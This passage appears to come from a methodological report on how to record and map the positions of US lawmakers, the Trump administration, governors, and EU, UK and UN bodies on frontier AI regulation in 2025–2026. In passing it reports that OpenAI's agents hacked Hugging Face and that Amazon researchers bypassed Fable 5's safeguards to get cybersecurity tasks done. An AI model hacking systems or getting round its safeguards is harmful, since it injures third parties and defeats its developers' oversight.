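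Public First offers a better comparison because it backed candidates from both parties with the same message. Gage reports that its Republicans mostly lost while its Democrats won, including Wiener and Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature. If a pro-safety stance had decided these races, the Republicans should have done better, so party seems to be the simpler explanation. In Florida's 25th district, where the two main networks backed opposing candidates, the Democratic wave helped the industry's side. Leading the Future had supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who beat Public First's Republican, Scott Singer.

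Jimmy Gomez, a Democratic congressman from California, lost to Angela Gonzalez-Torres after Guardrails Alliance spent money opposing Gomez and $300,000 supporting the challenger. A national swing to the Democrats doesn't explain the defeat of a sitting Democrat, so this race is the strongest evidence of the group's influence, although many local factors can affect a single race.

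## Recording the positions of legislators

Legislators leave more public evidence of their positions than companies do, because they vote and put their names to bills as well as making statements. Researchers also survey them. But little of this evidence concerns frontier AI, and the four sources measure different things.

| Source | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Roll calls | A choice by nearly every member on the same text | The reason for the vote, and every question that leaders keep off the floor |
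| Public statements | Views on matters that have never come to a vote | Which legal duties the member would accept |
| Surveys | Answers to identical questions | Members who don't reply, and usually the names of those who do |
| Bill sponsorship | A named member's support for a specific text | Opposition, because a member who dislikes a bill simply doesn't sign it |

### Roll calls

Congress has hardly voted on frontier AI. Eleven bills from a bipartisan AI package cleared a House committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, as Saxena reported. The two best-known votes, both in 2025, concerned a proposed ten-year freeze on state AI laws.

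On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to strike the freeze from a budget bill, but a vote to strike it does not by itself show that a senator opposed preemption. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who had championed the freeze, voted to strike it, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that by September 2026 Cruz was in talks on a federal bill that would stop states from enforcing their own laws on some AI risks.

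The other 98 had varied reasons. Axios (2025) reported that some Republicans thought their own states had good AI laws, and some objected that the freeze put popular internet grants at risk. A senator who voted to protect the grants took no position on AI. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat who cosponsored the amendment, defended state laws on robocalls and deepfakes but also welcomed the chance to write a national framework. A milder freeze had momentum until its Republican co-author, Marsha Blackburn, withdrew from the deal during the voting session, so the 99 probably include senators who would have accepted a shorter or narrower freeze. Once the freeze was certain to fail, a senator who still wanted it had little to gain by voting for it.

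NOMINATE, political scientists' standard method for placing members of Congress on a left–right line, excludes any roll call in which the losing side is smaller than 2.5%, according to Everson, Valelly and colleagues (2016), in *NOMINATE and American Political Development*. With all 100 senators voting, at least three must be on the losing side for the vote to count. The method therefore leaves out the vote on the freeze, where the minority was 1%.

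The exclusion makes sense because the method infers members' positions from who votes differently from whom. One hundred senators form 4,950 pairs. A 50–50 vote puts 2,500 of those pairs on opposite sides, while the 99–1 vote separated only 99, all of which include Tillis, so it doesn't help place Cruz relative to Cantwell. It isn't good evidence about Tillis either, since the method allows for occasional votes that don't fit a member's views, and a single dissent may be one of those.

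Other AI votes have the same defect. The Take It Down Act, which targets intimate images published without consent, passed the House 409–2. The DEFIANCE Act, on sexual deepfakes, passed the Senate by unanimous consent, which produces no roll call. Leaders tend to give floor time to AI bills that almost everyone supports, so even a long list of such votes would show very little about where members differ.

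The House vote of May 22, 2025 was on the whole budget bill, not specifically on the freeze on state AI laws inside it. The bill passed by 215 to 214, largely along party lines, as Hendrix and Lima-Strong reported in *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws* (2025). It ran to 1,037 pages and covered taxes, immigration, energy and defense. Leaders produced the final version at 10:40 p.m. the night before, which left members about eight hours to read it, according to The New York Times' *After Muscling Their Bill Through the House, Some Republicans Have Regrets* (2025).

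Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for the bill and then wrote that she had not known about the AI section and would have voted no if she had. The bill passed by one vote, so her opposition would have defeated it. Saying this afterward was easier than voting no, and Democrats had raised the provision during the debate. Still, her post is much better evidence of her position on preemption than her vote is, and a coder should record the post.

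The July vote supports leaving out the May vote. After the Senate removed the freeze, the House passed the bill again by 218 to 214, with every Democrat and two Republicans against, according to Inside Privacy, a law blog. If opposition to the freeze had decided many Democrats' votes in May, some of them should have switched. The comparison is imperfect because the Senate had changed other parts of the bill too, but the near-identical split suggests that members were voting on the president's agenda.

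### Public statements and the NOTUS database

Statements cover many more members than informative roll calls do. In June 2026 a reporter at NOTUS, a Washington news outlet, published a database built from members' public statements and the AI bills they had proposed. The reporter labeled each member generally "positive" toward AI, generally "critical" or "mixed". There was enough material to sort 256 of the 535 senators and representatives. (The party totals in the article, 134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents, add up to 255.)

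Nearly 70% of the Republicans were classified as positive and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15% of each party were classified the opposite way. That leaves more than 15% of Republicans and more than 25% of Democrats as "mixed". NOTUS concluded that views on AI in Congress now largely follow party lines, after several years in which the subject was unusually bipartisan. As recently as 2024, a House task force of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats agreed on 85 recommendations.

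More than half of Congress is missing from the database. Members who have said little about AI probably hold weaker views than those who have said a lot, so the split among the 256 members in the database may exaggerate the split in Congress as a whole.

The labels also changed after members saw them. The reporter emailed every member to ask whether their label was right. Ten agreed to interviews and 38 sent statements. Democratic communications staff sent anxious messages objecting that "critical" was too simple, and the final version has about a dozen fewer Democrats in that group. Almost nobody else complained, though one Democrat labeled "positive" objected, and one Republican's office asked to change the member's "mixed" label because the member was very positive.

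A dozen is about 9% of the Democrats in the database, so before the check nearly 70% of Democrats were critical, roughly matching the share of Republicans who were positive. Republicans look more united than Democrats in the published figures almost entirely because of the relabeling.

Dave Min, a California Democrat, was one of the legislators the reporter relabeled. Min had warned at a roundtable that if Congress did not prepare for AI's effects, "we're going to have a revolution on our hands". After the email, Min's office sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" before listing concerns about safety and jobs, and the reporter changed Min's label to "mixed". Neither statement mentions a rule that Min would support or oppose, so the new label doesn't reflect any known change in Min's position.

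"Mixed" therefore covers at least two kinds of member. Some see AI's benefits and dangers as balanced. Others may want strict rules but dislike being called critics of an industry that is popular or donates to campaigns. The method adds another kind, because NOTUS generally treated support for state AI laws as a sign of a critical attitude and support for faster permits for AI infrastructure as a sign of a positive one. A member who firmly held both views could be labeled "mixed" despite having two strong positions. A record of positions on rules should not treat "mixed" as meaning "moderate".

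The larger problem is that legislators' attitudes to AI are a poor guide to their positions on rules. NOTUS uses Mike Lee, a Utah Republican who wants permitting reform, as an example of a legislator who is positive about AI, but Lee also cosponsored the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companion chatbots for minors. Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, has said that AI is not "inherently bad", yet he wants to ban superintelligent systems permanently. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, told reporters in September 2026 that Congress could set guardrails against the gravest threats without losing the AI race. His remark is favorable to both AI and some frontier rules, and a single scale from critical to positive cannot record both.

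Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, coded six hearings that a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024, and found similar cases. The subcommittee's chair, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, spoke of AI's "enormously productive uses" and said of a pause in development, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach interprets the second remark as part of a belief that AI's development is inevitable, and argues that this belief left senators unwilling to slow it. Leach may be right about the mood of the hearings, but the remark is a forecast, and a coder should not record it as opposition to a pause. Two years later Blumenthal cosponsored a bill that would keep frontier models off the market until they passed a federal test.

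Statements also go out of date quickly. NOTUS collected its material before OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face that summer, and before a departing Anthropic researcher warned in September that AI could kill everyone within a decade. By then dozens of lawmakers from both parties were promoting new proposals, according to the Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, and Cruz said on television, "This is scary stuff." The Republican speaker of the House, Mike Johnson, kept warning against smothering innovation. Some of the June labels would surely differ if the reporter assigned them again, but a legislator who has only changed tone after an alarming week has not yet taken a position on a rule.

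### A survey of state legislators

Researchers can survey every member directly about rules. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) combines a survey of state legislators with four case studies of early state AI laws. The researchers emailed 7,355 legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states replied, a response rate of about 2%. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators. No one replied from California, which later passed the first of the three frontier laws.

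The respondents broadly agreed on aims. About two-thirds wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. When asked to choose, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans said that social and ethical risks were a major concern rather than something easy to address.

The parties disagreed about how to oversee AI. Formal government regulation was the preference of 67% of Democrats but only 38% of Republicans, and most Republicans wanted lighter oversight. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less likely to support building government expertise in AI. The parties differed on some uses of AI too. Half of Democrats but only 18% of Republicans thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, while the two parties gave almost the same answers on self-driving vehicles.

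Only about 43 Democrats took part, so a real gap of 15 points between the parties could easily fail to reach statistical significance. The findings of "no difference" are therefore weak evidence of agreement. The gaps of 30 points or more are more reliable, provided that the 2% who replied resemble those who didn't.

The case studies are attempts to explain when a new issue turns partisan. Jacobson and colleagues identify four possible triggers: how legislators define the problem, which policy tool they choose, who campaigns on the bill, and which existing policy area the bill falls into.

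Idaho's 2019 law on pretrial risk software shows that the way a problem is defined can affect support for regulation. The software estimates whether a defendant is safe to release before trial. Supporters first argued that it could be racially biased, and the bill required proof that it was not. Opponents denied that there was a problem. The Republican sponsor then argued for transparency instead and dropped the requirement to prove fairness, and the legislature voted unanimously to open the software's workings to the public. The bail industry had pushed for the law because software that helps release defendants without bail threatens its business. Companies that a technology disrupts can thus persuade Republicans to regulate it.

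In Illinois, legislators' support varied with the policy tool. A 2019 law required employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. It passed with support from both parties. Two years later, an amendment required some employers to report the race of applicants and hires. A small group of Republicans voted against it, even though it carried no penalties.

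Colorado had one partisan fight and one bipartisan law within a year. In 2021, ten insurance associations opposed a bill on AI in insurance pricing, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it, and the vote followed party lines. In 2022, the legislature restricted facial recognition by police and schools, a stricter measure, with support from some Republicans. Six academics spoke or wrote in favor, and only two industry witnesses opposed it. Combining schools with policing also kept the bill from becoming another argument about crime. Jacobson and colleagues call this choice of setting "subsystem shopping", or attaching a new issue to whichever policy area has the easiest politics.

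The study's most useful warning for frontier AI is about "pseudo-consensus", in which both parties vote for a light requirement for opposite reasons. Democrats may see it as a first step toward stricter rules, while Republicans may hope it will prevent them. A vote for published safety plans is therefore poor evidence that a legislator would also vote for outside audits. Coders should record positions on the two separately, even when one bill contains both.

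The survey and cases predate ChatGPT and every frontier law. The researchers looked only at bills that passed, so they could not observe a bill that partisanship had killed. Comparing the survey with the NOTUS database would not reliably show a trend toward polarization, because the survey asked state legislators about rules, while the database rated members of Congress on attitude. Some of the difference between the two would exist even if nobody had changed their mind.

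### Cross-party sponsors: the same target or the same remedy?

A Democrat and a Republican who sponsor a bill together may agree on what the law should require of certain companies, or only that those companies need restraining. The text of the bill usually shows which kind of agreement they have.

Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, are the best-known pair. Their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025 would set up a testing program for advanced AI at the Department of Energy. Developers would have to take part and could not sell a model across state lines until it met the program's safety criteria, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The bill would create the same veto over release as a licensing system, and few proposals in Congress go as far.

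They still supported the bill in September 2026, a year after introducing it, when they pressed congressional leaders for a vote and wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough", according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026). The pair is an exception to the pattern in the state survey, where Republicans preferred the lighter tools.

The bill shows only part of its sponsors' positions. With no vote scheduled, Hawley and Blumenthal can put off deciding how strict the criteria should be and what to do if testing falls behind. Their agreement on testing also doesn't show whether they agree on preemption. Reason's *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI*, an opinion piece in a libertarian magazine, says the bill would let the Energy Department nationalize a dangerous system. Because the magazine opposes the bill, a coder should check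 that claim against the bill's text before recording that either senator supports nationalization.

The same article argues that Republican AI bills tend to regulate the technology, while Democratic bills tend to punish people who misuse it. If so, legislators who sponsor a bill together across party lines would be unusual in agreeing on a remedy. But all four Republican bills it discusses are Hawley's, so the Republican pattern may be specific to him. One of the article's Democratic examples, Dick Durbin's AI LEAD Act, would make developers themselves liable for harm, and Hawley is the bill's only cosponsor.

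The GUARD Act, another bill by Hawley and Blumenthal, had twelve cosponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved it 22–0 on April 30, 2026. Newsmax's *Senate Panel Advances Bill on AI Chatbots for Kids* (2026) reports that the committee first limited the age checks to companion chatbots and softened the criminal prohibition on sexual conversations with minors, but raised the fine to $250,000 per offense. Cruz voted yes but said the bill needed more work, and that week he had introduced a rival bill based on family accounts managed by parents. Alex Padilla, a California Democrat, also voted yes but worried about the security of the data that age checks would collect. The committee members all agreed that chatbots can endanger children, but they agreed less about the remedy. The record should list Hawley and Blumenthal as supporters of the ban, and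 Cruz's entry should include his reservation and his rival bill.

When Reuters described the Senate's talks on catastrophic risk in September 2026, the senators had identified the problem they wanted to address but had not agreed on a remedy. Thune, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, were discussing a "duty of care" that would require developers to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. Under the proposal, the commerce secretary could demand proof and send in government auditors. But Reuters could not establish what would count as reasonable, and the senators were still debating how much power the government should have to block a release. A record of their positions could include Klobuchar's support for government testing, which she stated publicly. It should leave all three senators' positions on the duty of care open, because the account of it came from an unnamed aide and a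 lobbyist.

Some pairs of legislators agree on a remedy partly because it would require little. Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in September 2026. It would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Guidelines are the kind of light tool that Jacobson and colleagues found both parties could accept. The kill switch bill by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, is stricter because it would require developers to maintain a working way to shut their systems down. Recording both bills only as "bipartisan AI safety legislation" would hide that difference.

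### The incoming Congress

Democrats won both chambers in the midterms. From January 2027 they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to Lau and colleagues. Hakeem Jeffries of New York is due to replace Johnson as speaker, and Cruz will lose the chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, where the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill has been pending since 2025.

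Democrats still cannot legislate alone. Most Senate bills need 60 votes, so at least four Republicans would have to join a united Democratic caucus. If President Trump vetoed a bill, supporters would need two-thirds of each chamber, which means 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Party averages do not show whether those votes exist, so the best available evidence is the record of individual Republicans, such as Hawley and Moran, who have already signed on to a bill with a Democrat.

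Bills that have not passed expire at the end of a Congress, and their sponsors must introduce them again. Each reintroduction gives coders a new entry, and any changes to the text show whether the sponsors' terms have changed. Lori Trahan, the Democrat who wrote the FRONTIER Act, may go ahead with a revised version without her Republican partner, Jay Obernolte. A bill that nobody reintroduces is harder to interpret, because its sponsor may have lost the seat or chosen a better bill for the same purpose.

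The NOTUS labels do not cover newly elected members, and giving each new Democrat the typical Democratic label would be guesswork. For some of them, a state record can be used instead. Scott Wiener's authorship of SB 1047, for example, is firmer evidence of a position on frontier rules than exists for most sitting members. The entry should keep the original date of that record and say that it concerned state legislation, because a legislator who wanted California to act may prefer different terms for the whole country.

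In November, Moran and two Democrats, George Whitesides of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, launched an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House, with more than two dozen members. Joining links a legislator to the other members, as joining a trade group does for a company, but does not commit them to a particular rule. Democrats also disagree about whether to create a select committee on AI. Lieu has argued for one, while some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against it to protect their own jurisdictions. These positions do not show which rules a legislator favors, because a chair who wants to keep AI bills in an existing committee may favor strict rules or light ones.

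## Recording the positions of presidents, governors and agencies

Legislators mostly act in their own names, while presidents, governors and agency heads act for institutions. Staff draft an executive order and several departments revise it before the president signs, so the final text may be a compromise among officials who still disagree. A governor usually has to accept or reject a policy bill as a whole. An agency can use only the powers that existing laws give it, so its choice of tool may reflect those powers more than the rules its leaders want.

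A president's executive order stays in force after the president leaves office unless a successor revokes it. Because an institution's position can outlast the person who set it, each entry should name the office, the person who held it and the date.

### Acts first, then proposals, then speeches

Binding acts, such as executive orders, directives to companies, signed laws and vetoes, are the best evidence of an official's position, because somebody has to obey them and the official may have to defend them in court. Formal proposals, such as a recommendation to Congress or a draft statement that an agency publishes for comment, come next. Speeches, interviews and social media posts are the weakest evidence. If a president signs an order in June and mocks its purpose in September, the coder records both with their dates and keeps the order as the main entry until someone changes or revokes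 it.

The ranking needs care. An executive order binds federal agencies but not states or private companies, so it can state a position firmly yet have little direct effect. A directive to one company shows what officials did in one case, perhaps an emergency, and not necessarily what they want for every company. Requests are even harder to rank, because a company that depends on the government's goodwill may treat one as an order. The coder should record the request and the company's response separately.

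### Federal action against state AI laws

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), on December 11, 2025. It gave the attorney general 30 days to set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws, and the Commerce Department 90 days to list the "onerous" ones. States with laws on the list would lose part of their federal broadband money, as far as the law allowed.

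Although the order does not itself override any state law, it is strong evidence of the administration's position on preemption, because the administration committed lawyers and grant money to the effort. It is weaker evidence of the administration's position on frontier rules, because the only state law it describes is Colorado's on algorithmic discrimination and it does not mention catastrophic risk. Its objection to some compelled disclosures could still extend to laws like SB 53.

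Another section directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would override conflicting state laws. This helps a little in interpreting the White House's ambiguous letter against Utah's HB 286, because an administration that rejected all reporting duties would have had little reason to ask for a federal version. But the commission only had to consider the idea, and a very light federal standard might serve mainly to displace the state ones. The coder should record the administration as opposed to state disclosure rules and leave its position on a federal rule open.

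The legislative framework of March 20, 2026 ranks below the order because Congress can ignore it. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and David Sacks, then the special adviser for AI and crypto, made 27 recommendations in four pages, according to Digital Health Insights' *White House AI plan sets up clash in Congress* (2026). They wanted Congress to override state AI laws "that impose undue burdens" but let states keep their zoning powers and laws on fraud, children and consumers, according to Law360's *White House Pushes Congress To Override State AI Laws*.

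Whether the California, New York and Illinois laws would survive depends on what "undue" means, and the framework came without bill text. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Trump Administration AI Policy Framework Calls on Congress to Enact Legislation* (2026) lists Sacks's five themes as child safety, communities, creators, censorship and competitiveness, a list that does not include catastrophic risk. A coder cannot fill the gaps from the draft bill that Senator Marsha Blackburn released two days earlier, because although it broadly matched the framework's priorities, it differed on developers' liability, according to the law firm Alston & Bird.

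The December order also gave the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides state laws that make AI models alter "truthful outputs". The theory is that a state that forces a model to give false answers is forcing the model's developer to deceive customers. The deadline passed in March, and in July the commission sought comment on a formally proposed statement, which is not binding. If the final version follows the order's theory, it could threaten a law on algorithmic discrimination but would hardly affect a duty to publish a safety plan, because that duty does not change what a model tells its users.

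In October the Justice Department merged its AI task force into a larger Super Intelligence Task Force, which will also coordinate prosecutions of criminals and foreign agents who misuse AI. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) quotes a memo that assigns the earlier task force's work to the new one, so the change is not evidence that the department has given up on challenging state laws.

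### Voluntary reviews and compulsory export controls

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, and officials began drafting an order on early government access to such models. The White House had already invited AI executives to a signing in late May when Trump postponed it, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026). Trump said the order might threaten America's lead over China. The draft would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. The version he signed on June 2 allows 30 days, and some in the industry had pushed for 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

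Under the White House's signed text, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the director of the National Security Agency decides which models count as "covered frontier models". The test is a model's hacking ability, not the computing power used to train it, and the government measures that ability with classified benchmarks. Developers may then offer the government access before releasing the model to other trusted partners. Section 3(c) states that nothing in the scheme authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

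That disclaimer may partly reflect legal caution, despite its apparent opposition to licensing. The legal site Just Security pointed out that the administration could not lawfully have created a licensing system without a statute.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive followed reports that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to perform cybersecurity tasks that Anthropic had meant to block. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same. It could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*, an unnamed White House official told Politico that the directive was "a last resort" after hours of pleading with Anthropic to cooperate.

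Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) reports that the department let Anthropic release Mythos 5 to a limited group on June 26 and lifted the directive altogether on June 30. Also on June 26, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. By July 8 the administration had approved a broad launch.

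The Commerce Department had to stretch the law to do this, relying on provisions about military intelligence services in specific countries, including China and Russia. The law firm Mayer Brown, in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), found no precedent for using such grounds to require a license for every foreign person in the world. Adding models to the list of controlled goods would have been more natural, but an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog notes that the administration had scrapped the Biden-era rule that would have created the category for model weights. The choice of export controls is therefore weak evidence of what the administration would write into a statute.

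### Is this licensing?

Officials finished the framework for voluntary reviews in early August and told companies that they would not publish it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the result a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" in Semafor's *White House's AI framework close-hold fuels industry concerns*. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion from the left, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches it from the right. Agreement among rivals makes the description more credible, but a coder should count each person only once, however many articles they wrote. Adam Conner, for example, wrote the Center for American Progress piece and made the case again in October in *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

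The critics have good evidence. Commerce said foreign users of Anthropic's models needed a "license", which is a legal term, and OpenAI waited for approval before its broad launch. OpenAI had also just seen the government force a rival's models off the market, so it had reason to doubt that the government's request was optional.

However, there are reasons not to record the administration as a supporter of licensing. A licensing law would require every covered developer to apply and would normally state the grounds for refusal. Commerce, by contrast, acted against one company, for 18 days, under a law meant for another purpose. According to a leak relayed in The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), the reviews also exempt open-source models. A coder who entered "supports licensing" would also wrongly predict that the White House favors the Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill.

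The safest course is to make two entries for the administration on this question, one for its stated opposition to compulsory approval and one for its case-by-case control of releases. Averaging them into a "moderate" position would hide the conflict between them, which is itself a finding.

### The president's remarks in the fall of 2026

Trump's public remarks on AI guardrails changed within days. On September 13, after Anthropic's Dario Amodei had called for slower development, Trump told reporters in Ireland "We can put guardrails" but blamed "negative forces" for the warnings, according to the Associated Press' *Trump Downplays Need to Check AI* (2026). The next day he posted that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". That month he also called fears of an AI takeover a "hoax" in a phone call to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. In November,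 after the Democrats' midterm victory, he told CBS "I don't mind guardrails" and was open to working with Democrats on them, according to Financial Express' *'China has no guardrails'*.

None of these remarks mentions a specific rule, so they should not change an entry on safety plans, audits or liability. The September 14 post is still useful because in it Trump used the June intervention as an argument against new rules. He pointed out that the administration had already stopped Anthropic "from doing bad, or potentially bad" things, according to The Korea Times' *Trump dismisses need for guardrails as a 'SICK conspiracy' against AI* (2026). On this reading, the speeches and the export controls are consistent, because the president wants the power to intervene without a law that fixes when and how. The November remarks fit this reading less well.

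Between those remarks, on September 29, Trump signed a voluntary accord with six technology executives. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes its four layers: technical controls, an internal team that checks them, an external auditor and an independent committee of the company's board. The government does not appoint the auditor or prescribe how to test. On December 3, officials and companies agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Each company is to hire an auditor by December 31, 2026, a year before Illinois's audit duty begins, but faces no penalty if it doesn't.

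| Question | Best evidence | Entry for the administration |
|---|---|---|
| Safety plans and incident reports | Order 14365; letter against Utah's HB 286 | Opposes state duties; federal duty open |
| Outside audits | September accord | Supports voluntary audits; audit law open |
| Government access and power to block release | Order 14409; June export controls | Opposes licensing on paper; has restricted releases case by case |
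| States or Congress | Order 14365; March framework; FTC proposal | Supports preemption, with exceptions |
| Liability | March framework | Open |
| Pause or ban | Trump's remarks in September | Opposed, from speeches only |
| Combining frontier rules with other subjects | March framework | Supports a package on AI generally; frontier duties open |

### Disagreement inside the administration

Recording one row per question hides a dispute among the president's advisers. In May, Politico's sources described three groups, according to The Daily Beast's *Secret White House Rift Leaks After Trump’s Sudden U-Turn*. Sacks, who by then had moved to an outside advisory council, wanted less oversight. Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth and his under secretary for research, Emil Michael, wanted more oversight than the draft order offered. Chief of Staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent favored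 voluntary reviews.

By September, senior officials had met almost daily for months to plan possible guardrails, according to the Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI* (2026). The Daily Beast's *Major White House Split Leaks as Aides Freak Out*, which retells a Wall Street Journal report, says Wiles and Bessent started those meetings after Sacks persuaded Trump in a last-minute call to drop the May draft. The officials also discussed an industry-funded regulator. Trump decided against it on the advice of Huang, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, though Musk had publicly backed calls for more oversight.

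| Official | Position | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| David Sacks, adviser | Less federal oversight of new models | Unnamed officials; co-author of the March framework |
| Susie Wiles and Scott Bessent | Voluntary reviews in May; stronger safeguards by September | Unnamed officials |
| Sean Cairncross, national cyber director | A compromise with industry in May; stronger oversight by September | Unnamed officials |
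| Pete Hegseth and Emil Michael | Stricter controls than the May draft | Unnamed officials |
| JD Vance, vice president | Working with companies instead of regulating them | Public remarks, September 29 |
| Howard Lutnick, commerce secretary | Personal view open | Imposed and later lifted the June directive |

Vance's entry, from Robles (2026), *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, is the only one based on a public statement about frontier oversight. The others need a "reported" label because people who leak usually want something, and a White House spokesperson insisted that the team was united. Still, different news organizations described the same split months apart, and the review period shrank from 90 days to 30, as one would expect if Sacks had partly prevailed.

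The reports concern early access to models and a possible regulator, so they don't justify dividing the administration's entry on preemption, where Sacks's framework and the president's orders agree. The task force that Trump announced on October 4 did not settle the argument. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and both Vance and Bessent are members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

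### Governors

Governors who sign or veto frontier bills leave better evidence of their positions than the president does, because their signatures put duties on developers. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, a California Democrat, vetoed SB 1047, a bill from fellow Democrats that Google, Meta and OpenAI also opposed. Newsom objected in the veto message that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, but a year later signed SB 53, which also singles out models by the scale of their training. The stated reason for a veto is therefore a poor guide to what a governor will accept, and the coder should compare the duties in the two bills instead.

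Kathy Hochul of New York and JB Pritzker of Illinois, both Democrats, also signed frontier laws, but their positions should be recorded differently. Pritzker signed a law that requires yearly audits, which shows that he supports making them compulsory. Hochul negotiated the text of her state's law and signed it without an audit requirement. This shows that she would accept a law without audits, but not that she opposes them.

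Neither of the two Republican governors has signed a frontier AI law. Ron DeSantis of Florida objected to Trump's December order, as Newsom did, but argued that Congress could override state legislation while an executive order cannot. He therefore may not oppose preemption by federal statute. His proposals that month dealt with chatbots, parental controls and data centers, so his entries on safety plans and audits stay open. Spencer Cox of Utah has argued that states should help protect children and families from AI, and he signed a 2025 law on mental health chatbots. HB 286, a Republican legislator's safety bill that the Trump White House opposed, never reached Cox's desk, so he did not have to choose between them.

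DeSantis and Cox are closer to Newsom than to Trump on state authority. All the evidence on duties for frontier developers comes from Democrats, and the Republican governors' dislike of federal interference does not show their positions on those duties.

### The European Commission, Britain and the United Nations

The European Commission, the EU's executive, enforces the AI Act's binding rules on general-purpose models. Its guidelines extend the duty to report serious incidents to serious cybersecurity breaches of a model or its infrastructure, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. Unlike the act, these guidelines are not binding. The Commission's position has no real counterpart to American disputes over whether developers should report incidents at all. The EU does face the question of who makes the rules, but it has largely answered it,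 since the AI Act generally stops member states from adding their own restrictions.

Brussels and Washington have behaved more alike on access to new models. The day before Trump signed the June order, the Commission confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tests frontier models under voluntary arrangements with developers.

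There is less evidence of the British government's position on binding rules. Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to regulate the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models, but by December 2026 Parliament had passed no such law. The manifesto counts as a formal proposal and the missing law as a gap, because delay does not show that ministers have changed their minds. The newsletter techieray reports that the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority issued a joint statement after Mythos appeared, but a statement from financial authorities does not count as a position on rules for developers.

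The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, cannot bind governments or companies, so every entry for that office comes from the lowest tier of evidence. In 2023 Guterres welcomed the idea of an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. This idea raises a question like the American one over state and federal power, but between national governments and an international body. It leaves most of the other six questions unanswered.

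## Turning positions into a map with more than one dimension

A table of fifty actors' answers to seven questions has 350 cells, and few readers could tell from it who agrees with whom. Political scientists turn such tables into maps, on which actors who give similar answers appear close together. An actor's place on the map is its ideal point, the estimated location of the policy it would like best. Each dimension of the map is an independent line of disagreement.

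Most published maps of Congress use a single left-right line, but actors' views on developers' duties and on federal override may need separate lines.

### Twelve invented actors

Suppose a coder scores twelve invented actors on two questions: whether developers should have binding safety duties, and whether federal law should override state law. Support counts as +1 and opposition as −1. The actors come in four types.

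| Type | Number of actors | Safety duties | Federal override | Place on the A–B line | Place on the C–D line |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | −1 | +1 | −1.41 | 0 |
| B | 5 | +1 | −1 | +1.41 | 0 |
| C | 1 | +1 | +1 | 0 | +1.41 |
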